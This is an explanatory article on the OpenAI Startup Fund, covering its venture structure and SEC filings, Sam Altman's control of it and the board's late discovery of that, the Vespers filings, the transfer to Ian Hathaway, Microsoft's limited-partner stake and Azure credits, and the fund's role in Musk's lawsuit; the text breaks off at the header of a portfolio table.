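# Microsoft as an Investor in the OpenAI Startup Fund

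## What is the OpenAI Startup Fund?

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund that buys stakes in young companies, mainly ones that build products with artificial intelligence. OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, announced it in May 2021. Its first and main pool of money, OpenAI Startup Fund I (Fund I), holds no OpenAI money. According to the fund's website, the investors are "Microsoft and other OpenAI partners", and "OpenAI itself is not an investor". A second fund followed in August 2026 on different terms.

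Microsoft is the only one of those partners named on the website. Fortune (2023) reported, based on public filings and documents it had obtained, that the University of Michigan's $17.9 billion endowment had also invested in the fund.

OpenAI had an unusual structure in 2021. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and later set up a profit-making company inside the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board governed that company, which capped what its investors could earn. Microsoft put $1 billion in cash into OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) noted that some of this money might return to Microsoft as payment for cloud computing. When the fund appeared, Microsoft, its best-known investor, was already a large investor in OpenAI and supplied the computers that ran OpenAI's models.

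### The announcement

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the $100 million fund in a short video on 26 May 2021. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* reports that he did so at Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, held online that year. OpenAI would manage the fund, VentureBeat reported that day, and Microsoft and other partners would invest in it. The start-ups it backed would also get early access to OpenAI's systems and discounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

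Altman named healthcare, climate change and education as the fields he most wanted to back. He also named tools that make people more productive, such as personal assistants and semantic search, which matches a query's meaning, not just its words. The fund's website has since added law, energy and infrastructure, and the sciences, and no longer mentions climate change by name.

Altman said the fund was not a typical corporate venture fund because it would make "big, early bets" on a small number of companies, "probably no more than ten". Ten companies sharing $100 million would get about $10 million each, which is a lot for a new company.

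AI Business' *OpenAI launches $100m fund for startups with "big AI ideas"* (2021) doubted that the fund was unusual. The article objected that ordinary venture funds would also claim to make big, early bets, and that they back more companies because they have more money. It added that traditional investors had already put money into every field on Altman's list. The objection is a good one, since many independent venture funds also concentrate on a few investments. The OpenAI fund also did not stay that small. Clark's *OpenAI Dangles Perks and Early Access to Win Investments in AI Startups* later counted at least 16 companies. The fund's unusual feature was that OpenAI lent it a name and staff help while others supplied the capital.

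### How a venture fund works

Most venture funds are limited partnerships, which have two kinds of partner. The limited partners supply nearly all the money. They are usually institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, though companies and rich individuals also take part. Each signs a commitment to pay in up to a fixed sum over several years. The general partner, normally a small company that exists only for this purpose, runs the fund. When it wants to invest in a start-up, it sends the limited partners a capital call, and each pays its share. A fund with $175 million in commitments may therefore have very little in the bank at any time.

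A limited partner can normally lose no more than it has committed, and in return it stays out of running the fund. The general partner chooses the investments and is liable for the fund's debts. Limited partners do not ordinarily sit on the committee that selects investments. Large ones may get a place on an advisory committee, which typically reviews conflicts of interest and leaves the choice of start-ups to the general partner. Some early comment on the OpenAI fund missed this. Alex Norton, an analyst at Hyperion Research, told AIwire that whoever represented Microsoft on the selection committee would influence which AI technologies succeeded.

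There is usually a third entity, the management company, which employs the staff, studies possible deals, advises the general partner and deals with the regulator. Often the same few people own both the general partner and the management company. They keep the two separate partly to contain liability and partly so that one management company can manage several funds, each with its own general partner.

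A venture fund gets money back when a larger company buys one of its start-ups or when a start-up lists its shares on a stock exchange. In the simplest arrangement, the limited partners first recover everything they paid in. The partners then divide the rest, commonly 80% to the limited partners and 20% to the general partner. That 20% is called carried interest, or "carry", and it is how successful venture investors make their fortunes. The management company is funded by a separate yearly fee, often 2% of commitments, which it collects whether or not the investments do well.

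In a hypothetical example, a $175 million fund charges a 2% fee and 20% carry, and its investments eventually bring in $350 million.

- The management company receives 2% of $175 million, or $3.5 million a year.
- The gain is $350 million less $175 million, which leaves $175 million. The general partner takes 20% of that, or $35 million.
- The limited partners share the other $315 million. One that had put in $50 million would get back $90 million.

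At a constant rate, the fee would add up to another $35 million over ten years, though many funds lower it after the first few years. That $35 million would normally come out of the commitments, leaving the managers only $140 million to invest, which they would have to multiply by two and a half to reach $350 million. These percentages are industry conventions and do not come from the OpenAI Startup Fund's own contracts.

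The owner of the general partner therefore makes the decisions and normally receives the carry. A limited partner is entitled to a share of the profits but has little say in how the managers earn them.

### The legal entities and their filings

Fund I follows the standard pattern, with one entity in each role.

| Role | Entity in Fund I | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | OpenAI Startup Fund I, L.P. | Holds the money and the stakes in start-ups |
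| General partner | OpenAI Startup Fund GP I, LLC | Runs the fund and answers for its debts |
| Management company | OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC | Advises the fund and reports to the regulator |
| Limited partners | Microsoft and others | Supply the money |

All three companies in the table were formed in Delaware in July 2021, according to Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous compilation of corporate records. The partnership therefore did not yet exist when Altman announced the plan for the fund in May. All three companies have OpenAI in their names, but OpenAI did not own the general partner. Altman legally controlled the fund until 2024, when he transferred control to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage it since 2021.

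Most public information about the fund's size comes from two forms filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator. One is Form D. Shares in a limited partnership are securities under American law, but a fund that sells them privately can file this short notice instead of making the long disclosures required of a public company. The SEC's *Form D* (2024) for one of the fund's later vehicles is headed "Notice of Exempt Offering of Securities". The form records how much the fund wants to raise, how much it has sold, the date of the first sale, the number of investors and the people in charge. It does not name the investors, so no Form D could confirm Microsoft's part in Fund I. That part is public because OpenAI announced it and the fund's website repeats it.

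Fund I's first Form D dates from October 2021. By then the target had grown from the announced $100 million to $150 million, according to VC Beast's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a data vendor's profile that draws on the filings. The amended form of 24 May 2023 shows $175.25 million, all of it sold. According to Nongaap's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a newsletter article on the fund's paperwork, that form lists 14 investors. The article also offers a speculative theory about the fund's management, but the $175.25 million it reports matches the figure in VC Beast and Ithildin.

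The other document is Form ADV, in which an investment adviser reports to the SEC who owns it and which funds it manages. The adviser here is the management company, which has been on file with the SEC since 20 December 2021, according to FINTRX's *OpenAI Startup Fund Management, LLC*. The form gives each fund's gross asset value, which is the current estimated worth of everything the fund holds, before subtracting debts. This value rises and falls with the estimated price of the start-ups, whereas Form D reports the money investors have agreed to put in. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* (2024) gave $175 million in commitments and a "gross net asset value" of $325 million, neither of which is the fund's profit. The quoted phrase mixes two measures, since a net value has debts subtracted and a gross value does not.

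Form ADV also includes the number of beneficial owners a fund has. Nongaap found 742 for Fund I as of 30 March 2023, but only 14 investors on the Form D from two months later, and treated the gap as a warning sign. The forms may simply count differently. If one or two of the 14 investors were themselves pools of many people's money, a count of investors would include each pool once, while a count of beneficial owners might include the people behind it. That would explain the difference, but nobody has confirmed it.

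The same filings explain why sources give different launch dates. Synced's *OpenAI Sets Up $100 Million Startup Fund Joined by Microsoft* gives 26 May 2021, the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI Startup Fund* says the fund started "at the end of 2021 with $175 million". The end of 2021 is a reasonable date for the start of business, since the first sale came in October and the management company appeared in SEC records in December. However, the filings first show the $175 million total in May 2023. Business Post's *OpenAI raises $175m for startup investment fund* reported the closing of a fund at more than $175 million, which was the 2021 fund at its final size but could easily be mistaken for a new one.

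### How it differs from a corporate venture fund

Large technology companies often invest in start-ups through their own venture funds. Microsoft founded its fund, M12, in 2016. *Microsoft gave its venture fund $275 million this year* (Jones, 2024) reports that Microsoft adds money to M12 every year from its balance sheet, including $275 million in that fiscal year, for a portfolio of 110 active investments. Microsoft alone provides the money, controls the fund and keeps any profit. Since 2023, M12 has chosen start-ups that fit Microsoft's priorities in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

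Fund I divides among several parties the roles that Microsoft combines in M12. OpenAI provides the name and technical help, Microsoft and the other limited partners provide the capital, and a general partner that OpenAI did not own has the legal power to invest it. VCPost describes the fund as functioning like a corporate venture unit but raising its money outside, and *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet* calls the structure "unusual". Microsoft owns M12, but it is one of 14 investors in Fund I and, as is usual for a limited partner, is not closely involved in the fund's decisions.

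OpenAI's second fund looks much more like M12. Clark's *Who Could Lead OpenAI's VC Fund?* reported that, while Fund I was still young, OpenAI's representatives were telling venture investors its successor would be far larger. According to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), OpenAI Startup Fund II made its first sale on 11 August 2026 and raised $400 million, all from OpenAI's own balance sheet. VC Beast's page on both funds says that OpenAI is not an investor, which is true only of the first. If OpenAI did pay for the whole of the second, Microsoft has no stake in it as a limited partner, and its role in the OpenAI Startup Fund is confined to the money from 2021 to 2023.

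## Who owned and controlled the fund?

Sam Altman legally owned and controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund from its start in 2021 until March 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (15 February 2024) reported his ownership, citing federal securities filings. Neither OpenAI nor its nonprofit owned the fund, although Altman had once called it a "corporate venture fund". Its ownership set it apart from other corporate funds, a few of which, Axios noted, also take money from outside investors such as Microsoft.

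### What "owned" meant

Two weeks later, *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (Massa and Galpotthawela, 2024), a Bloomberg article that also ran in Fortune, reported that regulatory filings showed Altman owning "more than 75% of the fund". Taken literally, that would give him over $130 million of a $175 million fund and leave the rest to Microsoft and everyone else. Yet in the same article, OpenAI's spokesperson, Steve Sharpe, said Altman had invested none of his own money.

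The 75% figure almost certainly refers to the management company (number 318221 in the regulator's records). Form ADV gives each owner's stake in the company as a range, and the top range is "75% or more". The form covers the funds in a separate schedule, so someone can own nearly all of the management company without owning any of the money it manages.

Altman owned the management company and also controlled the general partner. The amended Form D of 24 May 2023 lists him as "Manager of the General Partner", according to Nongaap. Owning the management company alone would not have let him run the fund.

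One person can control a general partner while another has the right to its carried interest. A limited liability company runs on a private contract among its members, which can give one person every vote and another all the profit. OpenAI describes such an arrangement. Sharpe said that Altman would not profit from the fund's gains. If so, he would have received none of the general partner's $35 million in the earlier example, though it is unclear from Sharpe's statement who would.

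Control of the fund is valuable even without a share of the profit, because the person in charge decides which start-ups get its money and early access to OpenAI's systems. Altman was also a large start-up investor himself. Massa and Galpotthawela traced $1.2 billion of his wealth to a group of venture funds called Hydrazine Capital. If the OpenAI fund had backed a company in which he already held shares, he could have gained without receiving any money from the fund. Neither Axios nor Bloomberg reported such a case, but a board would want to know about this kind of conflict in advance.

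### OpenAI's explanation

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly and that, given its structure, the easiest way was "to put it in Sam's name". The spokesperson added, "We have always intended for this to be temporary."

The first part is plausible. Given OpenAI's capped-profit structure, its owning the fund's general partner would have raised legal and tax questions that an individual owner avoids. The second part, speed, explains why Altman was chosen as the owner in 2021 but not why he was still the owner in 2023. Fund I made its first sale in October 2021. By May 2023 it had finished raising money, so there was no longer any hurry to start, and Altman was still the manager. The change of control appears in a filing of 29 March 2024, 29 months after the first sale.

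Altman raised the money from the outside limited partners himself and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund*. This is a more active role than the formal one suggested by the phrase "in Sam's name."

Axios called the arrangement "a significant risk" because OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, though it took him back within days. Axios asked whether he could have kept the fund if he had stayed dismissed, and whether any contract prevented that. OpenAI did not answer the question about a contract. It said only that it might need to re-examine its governance structure and wanted to establish a new board before changing the fund.

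Venture fund contracts often let the limited partners remove a general partner or halt new investments when a named person leaves. If Fund I's contract has such a clause, the right would belong to Microsoft and the other investors, not to OpenAI. OpenAI could have withdrawn its name, its staff and early access to its models, which would have hurt the fund badly, but Altman would still have controlled the stakes the fund had already bought. Meyer (2024) recalls in *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* that Microsoft briefly hired Altman during those days. If he had stayed there, a Microsoft employee would have controlled an OpenAI-branded fund in which Microsoft had invested.

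### How the board found out

OpenAI announced the fund publicly in 2021, but by several accounts its directors did not know who owned it. The most detailed account is by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed dozens of people for *The Optimist* (2025), her book on Altman. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a director overheard someone mention the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* draws on the same material and adds that the director heard the fund was not paying money to its intended investors. The board then took months to learn that Altman owned the fund.

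Rude Vulture, a minor website, gives a slightly different account, citing deposition testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It says entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering questioned Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director and the chief executive of Quora, about possible conflicts of interest. The two accounts may describe the same evening, but D'Angelo's part in it needs a better source.

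According to TBPN Digest, OpenAI executives first told the directors that the arrangement was a temporary tax measure, and later that it had simply been faster to set the fund up that way. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi, who also worked from Hagey's reporting, attributes the tax explanation to Altman himself. OpenAI gave Axios the second explanation in February 2024. Both could be true, since using Altman's name may have been faster because it avoided a tax problem. Still, the change in explanation gave the directors reason to wonder whether there was another one.

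In Altman's defence, the Form D that lists him as manager of the general partner was public by late May 2023, around the time of the dinner party. But directors do not usually search securities filings to learn what their chief executive owns. They expect him to tell them, particularly when the asset carries the company's name.

The New York Times, as quoted by Nongaap, reported a broader worry among some directors, who "grew concerned" that Altman was using the fund "to skirt accountability from OpenAI's nonprofit governance structure". The board had authority over OpenAI and whatever OpenAI owned, so a fund that belonged to Altman personally fell outside its authority, whether or not anyone had planned it that way. OpenAI's general answer was that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, which addresses a suspicion of personal gain but not the directors' complaint about oversight.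 OpenAI had also said in December 2023 that he was transparent with the board about his investments, in reply to *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023), an article about a separate fund of his.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund, even as he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was "disappointed that Miss Toner continues to revisit these issues", according to Meyer. It pointed to an independent review of the dismissal, which had concluded that the board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

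That reply does not deny that Altman kept his ownership of the fund from the board. The review's list covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and partners, but not what Altman told his directors. The stated reason for his dismissal was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner's complaint about disclosure holds whether or not he profited, but her statement is weaker on his financial interest. Owning the fund was not the same as having a financial interest in OpenAI, and if OpenAI is right about the profits, it gave him little financial interest of any kind.

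The fund's contribution to the dismissal is harder to judge. Al-Sibai presents its discovery as the point at which the directors' doubts about Altman began to reach a crisis. In the summaries by TBPN Digest and Zvi, it is one item on a long list. Toner found that only one of three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had the safety approval Altman had claimed for all three. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, complained about his management. Altman also reportedly told one director, falsely, that another wanted Toner off the board, which Zvi considers sufficient grounds for dismissal on its own. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss him on 16 November 2023. The fund seems to have damaged the board's trust in Altman at a bad moment, but it probably would not have led to his dismissal by itself.

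Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and the jury heard several of these people's accounts. In a recorded deposition, Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss Altman, described resistance to oversight. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman testified on 12 May. The Mendocino Voice reported that he blamed his dismissal on miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and that he said he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying he was "not trying to deceive the board".

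Press reports of both testimonies concern Altman's candour in general and do not mention the fund. His claim of full disclosure is hard to reconcile with Toner's and Hagey's accounts, unless he meant only conflicts over particular deals. The judge later dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so their dismissal does not settle what Altman told his directors about the fund.

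### The Vespers filings

One set of public records gives a different answer to the question of who ran the fund in 2023. On 3 April of that year somebody filed a document with California's Secretary of State that named a company called Vespers Inc. as manager of the fund's general partner. Nongaap, which drew attention to the records on 28 March 2024, sets out the sequence:

- Vespers Inc. was itself only created on 3 April 2023. The filing of that day also moved the general partner's address from OpenAI's San Francisco offices to Irvine, in southern California.
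- On 2 May a further filing described the business of Vespers as "Assistive Intelligence Services" and gave an address in Santa Ana, which turned out to be in an affordable-housing complex.
- On 24 May the fund's amended Form D, filed with the SEC, listed Altman as the general partner's manager.
- On 16 August a new California filing restored the San Francisco address and dropped Vespers.

Rafieyan (2024) reported in Business Insider that OpenAI called the documents "fabricated" and said the person they listed as chief executive of Vespers did not exist. Best of AI's summary of that report, *A seemingly fake person was running OpenAI's $175 million startup fund* (2024), adds that OpenAI said it first heard of the filing from a journalist in July 2023. OpenAI filed a correction in August and did not report the matter to any authority. An executive of the company that runs the housing complex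 knew of no businesses operating there.

Nongaap speculates that Vespers was a front company through which Altman or others could carry out transactions without attaching their names. The case rests mainly on timing. A sale of about $500 million in OpenAI shares began a week after the first Vespers filing, and the fund reported its final total the following month. No document connects Vespers to either event, and Nongaap concedes that the whole theory may be a "hallucination".

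OpenAI's account fits the evidence better. States generally do little to check who signs a business filing, as the author himself notes, so a stranger could have submitted these. A California filing of this kind also only reports who manages a company and does not transfer control, which depends on the company's own contract. The federal form of 24 May, filed while California's records still listed Vespers, lists Altman as in charge. The August correction came soon after the journalist's call in July. OpenAI's limited response weakens its account. A company that finds a forged document purporting to hand a $175 million fund to a stranger would normally be expected to tell the police or the state, and OpenAI has not explained why it did neither. The episode also shows that nobody at the fund was checking its state records closely.

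### The transfer to Ian Hathaway

An SEC filing dated 29 March 2024 showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the fund. Primack first reported the change for Axios on 1 April, in *Sam Altman no longer controls the OpenAI Startup Fund*. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021. According to Nairametrics (2024), OpenAI said he had overseen the fund's accelerator, its programme for very young companies. He had also led several of the fund's investments.

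In a statement reproduced by Quartz, OpenAI called the original structure "a temporary arrangement" that had involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". OpenAI said the change "provides further clarity".

Reuters and Quartz both wrote that OpenAI had removed Altman as the owner, which is more accurate politically than legally. OpenAI did not own the general partner, so Altman had to agree to hand over control unless an unpublished contract gave OpenAI the right to replace him. Some reports also said that he was no longer "a general partner", a phrase that in venture capital often means a senior person at a fund rather than the legal entity that runs it.

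Hathaway had taken charge of part of the operation before Axios reported Altman's ownership. On 2 February 2024, thirteen days before that report, the fund filed a Form D for its first special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate partnership that raises money outside the main fund. Hathaway signed it as "Managing Member of the General Partner", according to Ithildin. That SPV and its general partner dated from 5 December 2023, less than three weeks after Altman's dismissal. Hathaway also signed the first Form D of all five later SPVs, and Altman appears on none of them. Ithildin infers that the crisis prompted the new arrangement. The dates are consistent with this, and they suggest that OpenAI was moving new business away from Altman before the press asked about his ownership. They also make it odder that Altman kept control of Fund I, which held far more money, until the end of March.

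After the first SPV, Hathaway's title changed to "Manager of the Managing Member of the General Partner", which he holds on the other five. The managing member is another company, which part-owns and runs the general partner. Hathaway runs that company, but a manager need not be an owner, so his title does not show who owns it.

The management company's ownership is also unclear. As of June 2026, FINTRX's profile of the firm described its owners as "a domestic entity and an individual" without naming either. The individual is probably Hathaway, the only contact on the profile. The entity could be his own holding company, an OpenAI company or something else.

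OpenAI therefore does not appear to have gained control of the fund when Altman gave it up. The 2024 filing transferred the fund from Altman to Hathaway, and no public report identifies OpenAI as an owner of the management company or of Fund I's general partner. In practice the fund remains close to OpenAI. FINTRX lists the management company at 1455 3rd Street in San Francisco, the address of OpenAI's headquarters, and the fund still depends on OpenAI for its name and for the technical access it offers start-ups. Hathaway would find it hard to run the fund against OpenAI's wishes. But if he and OpenAI fell out, the legal position would be much as it was with Altman in November 2023. The person in charge of the general partner would control the investments, and any power to remove him would depend on contracts that neither OpenAI nor the fund has published.

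## What did Microsoft put in, and what did it get?

Microsoft invested in Fund I, but the filings and news reports on the fund do not give the amount. OpenAI named Microsoft as an investor at the launch in May 2021 without giving a figure, and Axios described the company in 2024 as one of the fund's outside limited partners.

Elon Musk and xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) says Microsoft holds a "significant ownership interest" in Fund I, which is the nearest thing to a description of the stake's size. The complaint cites an earlier document in the court file but gives no percentage or dollar sum. Musk was suing Microsoft at the time and had reason to make its stake sound large. The only firm limit on the stake is the fund's total of $175.25 million. Dividing that total by the 14 investors would not give a reliable estimate, because commitments to the same fund often differ widely.

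### What a limited partner may do

Besides its share of the profits, a limited partner usually receives regular reports and yearly accounts. It votes only on matters listed in the partnership agreement, such as changing the agreement, extending the fund's life or replacing the general partner.

A limited partner that goes further risks losing its limited liability. Under the traditional American rule, a limited partner that takes part in controlling the business may become liable for the business's debts, as a general partner is. Suppose an investor negotiated a loan for a fund, and the bank reasonably believed the investor was a general partner. If the fund failed to repay, the bank could try to collect from the investor. Modern state laws commonly reduce this risk by listing activities that do not count as control, such as advising the general partner. Fund I is a Delaware partnership,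 and Delaware's rule is in section 17-303 of its limited partnership act.

Fund I's partnership agreement is not public, so Microsoft's rights are unknown. Large investors often use private side letters to negotiate extra terms, such as more detailed reports, a place on the advisory committee or the chance to invest more money alongside the fund. Microsoft was in a good position to ask for such terms because the fund was offering start-ups discounts on Microsoft's cloud service, but there is no public evidence that Microsoft did so.

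### Customers for Azure

VentureBeat reported at the launch that the fund's start-ups would get their Azure discounts as credits. Credits let a start-up run its software on Azure without paying until they run out. By then its engineers have usually built the product around Azure's databases and security tools, and moving to another provider would take months of work, so many companies stay and start paying.

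This income would be separate from any return on the fund. Microsoft shares the fund's profits with 13 other investors and, very likely, with whoever receives the carry, but it keeps everything a start-up pays for Azure, even if the fund loses money on that start-up.

Early access to OpenAI's models could help Azure too. OpenAI had agreed to train and run its models on Azure as part of Microsoft's 2019 investment. A start-up that sent requests to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model in 2021, was therefore using Microsoft's computers even if it kept its own software on Amazon's cloud. VentureBeat reported that more than 300 apps were already using GPT-3 and producing over 4.5 billion words a day. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to build GPT-3 into its own products, and successful start-ups would help show other businesses what the model could do.

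Musk's lawyers alleged that OpenAI spent less than $230,000 on all Microsoft products and services in the two and a half years after the 2019 investment. If so, Microsoft gained experience and influence from OpenAI's usage well before it earned much revenue from it.

Clark's article in The Information described OpenAI's investing as a strategy that "could tie a generation of young companies" to its models and Microsoft's cloud. There are no public figures on how many of the start-ups used their credits or stayed with Azure afterwards, so the effect is hard to judge. Big cloud companies routinely give credits to start-ups, and Microsoft did not need a venture fund to do so. The fund's advantage was combining the credits with early access to OpenAI's models, which Amazon and Google could not offer.

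Microsoft had reason to want that advantage. According to the *Second Amended Complaint*, it held about 24% of the cloud computing market at the end of 2023, behind Amazon's 31% and ahead of Google's 11%. Microsoft's direct investment in OpenAI had a similar strategic purpose. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Microsoft had wanted insight into AI at a time when Google seemed to be pulling ahead. He said it had invested in OpenAI without expecting profits, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Scott was talking about the direct investment, but a small commitment to the fund fits the same thinking.

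### The direct stake in OpenAI

Microsoft's share of Fund I is separate from its shares in OpenAI, which are worth far more. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI and owned 27% of it after the 2025 restructuring, while the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned 26%. Even all of Fund I's $175.25 million is only about 1.3% of Microsoft's direct investment in OpenAI.

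The gap in current value is even wider. One of OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in Musk's case that the foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets. If most of that is the foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, Microsoft's slightly larger stake is worth about the same. Fund I's entire portfolio had a reported gross value of $325 million in 2024, less than 0.2% of that amount.

Microsoft's better-known rights also came from its dealings with OpenAI itself. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) stated that a January 2023 agreement gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology up to the point of artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. After Altman's dismissal, Microsoft also held a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

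Some critics have confused the two investments. Nongaap quotes a June 2023 class action in which lawyers alleged that Fund I had supplied initial funding for OpenAI, L.P., the company's for-profit arm, and that some of the fund's investors had received a share of it. The first claim can't be right, because OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019 and has admitted in court that Fund I dates from 28 July 2021. There is also no document showing that a stake in the fund brought a stake in OpenAI.

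### Two investments that depended on Altman

Until March 2024, Altman ran both OpenAI and the fund. He answered to OpenAI's board as chief executive, but because he controlled the fund's general partner, he would normally also have owed duties to Microsoft and the other limited partners. Fund contracts often reduce those duties.

OpenAI's work for the fund could conflict with its own business. Giving the fund's start-ups early access to a new model took up OpenAI's staff time and gave them a head start that other companies might have paid for. The benefit went to the start-ups and, through them, to the fund's investors. Microsoft had invested in both OpenAI and the fund, while OpenAI's nonprofit had no stake in the fund.

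Suppose a favour of this kind moved $1 million in value from OpenAI to the fund's stakes. Microsoft, which now owns 27% of OpenAI, would lose $270,000 as a shareholder. If the general partner took the usual 20% of the gain, the limited partners would share $800,000, so Microsoft would gain overall only if it held more than about 34% of the fund. The foundation would lose $260,000 and recover nothing. Real favours need not work this way, since a start-up that does well may become a large customer of OpenAI. But someone independent of the fund should have been weighing the costs and benefits, and several directors did not know that Altman owned it.

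Microsoft probably knew that Altman ran the fund's general partner. He raised the money from the limited partners himself, and an investor that signs a partnership agreement normally learns who runs the general partner. If so, Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers, knew about Altman's role before OpenAI's board did.

### Fourteen investors or 742?

Most of Microsoft's fellow investors are unnamed, and their number is uncertain. The Form ADV figure of 742 beneficial owners is earlier than the Form D figure of 14 investors, so people joining later cannot explain the difference.

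The most likely explanation is still that some of the 14 are pools of other people's money. The federal rules behind Form ADV's question sometimes require a fund to count the people in such a pool, but they do not normally require it to count the shareholders of an ordinary operating company. Microsoft, with its millions of shareholders, would therefore count once on either form.

If 13 of the 14 investors counted once each, the last would have to be a pool with 729 members, perhaps an investment vehicle for a bank's wealthy clients or a company's employees. Several smaller pools could also produce the same total.

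The figure could also be a mistake. Nongaap found another strange number in a form for the management company's staff retirement plan, which had five members and $31,985 in assets. The plan was listed with a $441 million fidelity bond, which is insurance against theft by the people who handle the money. Nongaap took this as a possible sign of a very valuable hidden asset. A data-entry error is more plausible, and whoever made it may have made others. Only the fund's list of investors could settle the question, and it would also show how much Microsoft committed.

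### The fund in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit might have made such records public. His *Complaint* (2024), filed on 5 August that year, named Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and a long list of companies as defendants. Eleven of the companies belonged to the fund: the management company, Fund I and its general partner, and four SPVs with a general partner each. Musk added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024, as The Tribune reported.

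Musk's lawyers alleged that the fund's entities were part of a corporate "web" built to profit from the nonprofit's assets. They also alleged that Altman controlled Fund I and stood to profit personally from its association with OpenAI. They made both allegations "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes them but does not claim direct knowledge. The allegation that Altman controlled the fund was out of date by November 2024, since Hathaway had taken over in March.

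OpenAI answered the allegation about Altman with one word, "Denied". Under federal rules, a defendant that disputes only part of an allegation should admit the rest, so the denial covers both his control in 2025 and any personal profit, but not his control before March 2024. The denial of profit formally repeats what OpenAI had told the press, but a pleading is not evidence. OpenAI also admitted the dates when the fund's entities were formed, which match those in Ithildin's compilation.

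Musk's broader complaint about the fund is stronger. The fund used OpenAI's name, staff and unreleased models, which all came from a group that a charity controlled, while much of the profit would go to Microsoft and other outsiders. OpenAI could reply that the start-ups became customers and put its technology to good use. Whether the charity got a fair return also depends on who receives the carry, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

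The court never reached this question. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject four of Musk's claims without a trial, arguing mainly that he had no standing to sue, that nobody had misled him and that he had waited too long. The judge refused in January 2026 and sent the case to a jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The fund's entities were still defendants that April, when OpenAI (2026) responded to Musk's list of proposed remedies. The same lawyers represented the fund's entities, Altman and OpenAI throughout, another sign that the fund remained close to OpenAI even though OpenAI did not own it.

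At trial, Microsoft faced a claim of aiding and abetting, and the judge told the jurors that clearing OpenAI would also clear Microsoft. On 18 May 2026 they took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was based on timing, it is not evidence for or against what his lawyers alleged about the fund.

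### OpenAI's IPO filing

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public through an initial public offering (IPO) is another possible source of disclosure. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, reported on 8 June that the company had submitted paperwork to the SEC. The main document, the S-1, includes a prospectus describing the company's business, finances and risks to investors. A confidential S-1 lets the SEC begin its review without making the finances public, as Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don't expect market debut to be imminent* explains, so the June filing added nothing to the public record of the fund. OpenAI said that it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while".

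A public version of OpenAI's S-1 would probably describe its significant related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and its own executives, directors or large shareholders. That group includes both Altman and Microsoft. In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expects closer scrutiny of these transactions and of Altman's investments. An S-1 normally has to cover the last three full financial years, so a prospectus based on OpenAI's 2025 or 2026 accounts would include the months in early 2024 when Altman still controlled the fund. One based on its 2027 accounts would only have to go back to the start of 2025.

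Even then, Microsoft's commitment might stay private. The disclosure rule covers deals in which OpenAI itself took part, such as supplying the fund with staff or early access. Microsoft made its commitment to a partnership that OpenAI did not own, so OpenAI may not have to disclose the amount.

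## What did the fund invest in, and how has it done?

The fund announced its first large investments in November 2022, eighteen months after it launched. Over about two weeks, it led funding rounds in Mem, Descript, Speak and Harvey. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, a week after the last of these deals, so the fund chose all four companies before the surge in AI investment that followed.

Start-ups raise money in rounds. Investors call the first sizeable one the seed round and later ones Series A, Series B and so on. Each round sets a valuation, which is the price of the whole company implied by what the newest investors paid for their shares. Most of the sums below are for entire rounds and include other investors' money. The amount the fund itself invested is seldom public.

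| Company | Product | First known round with the fund | Latest known valuation or fate |
|---|---|---|---|
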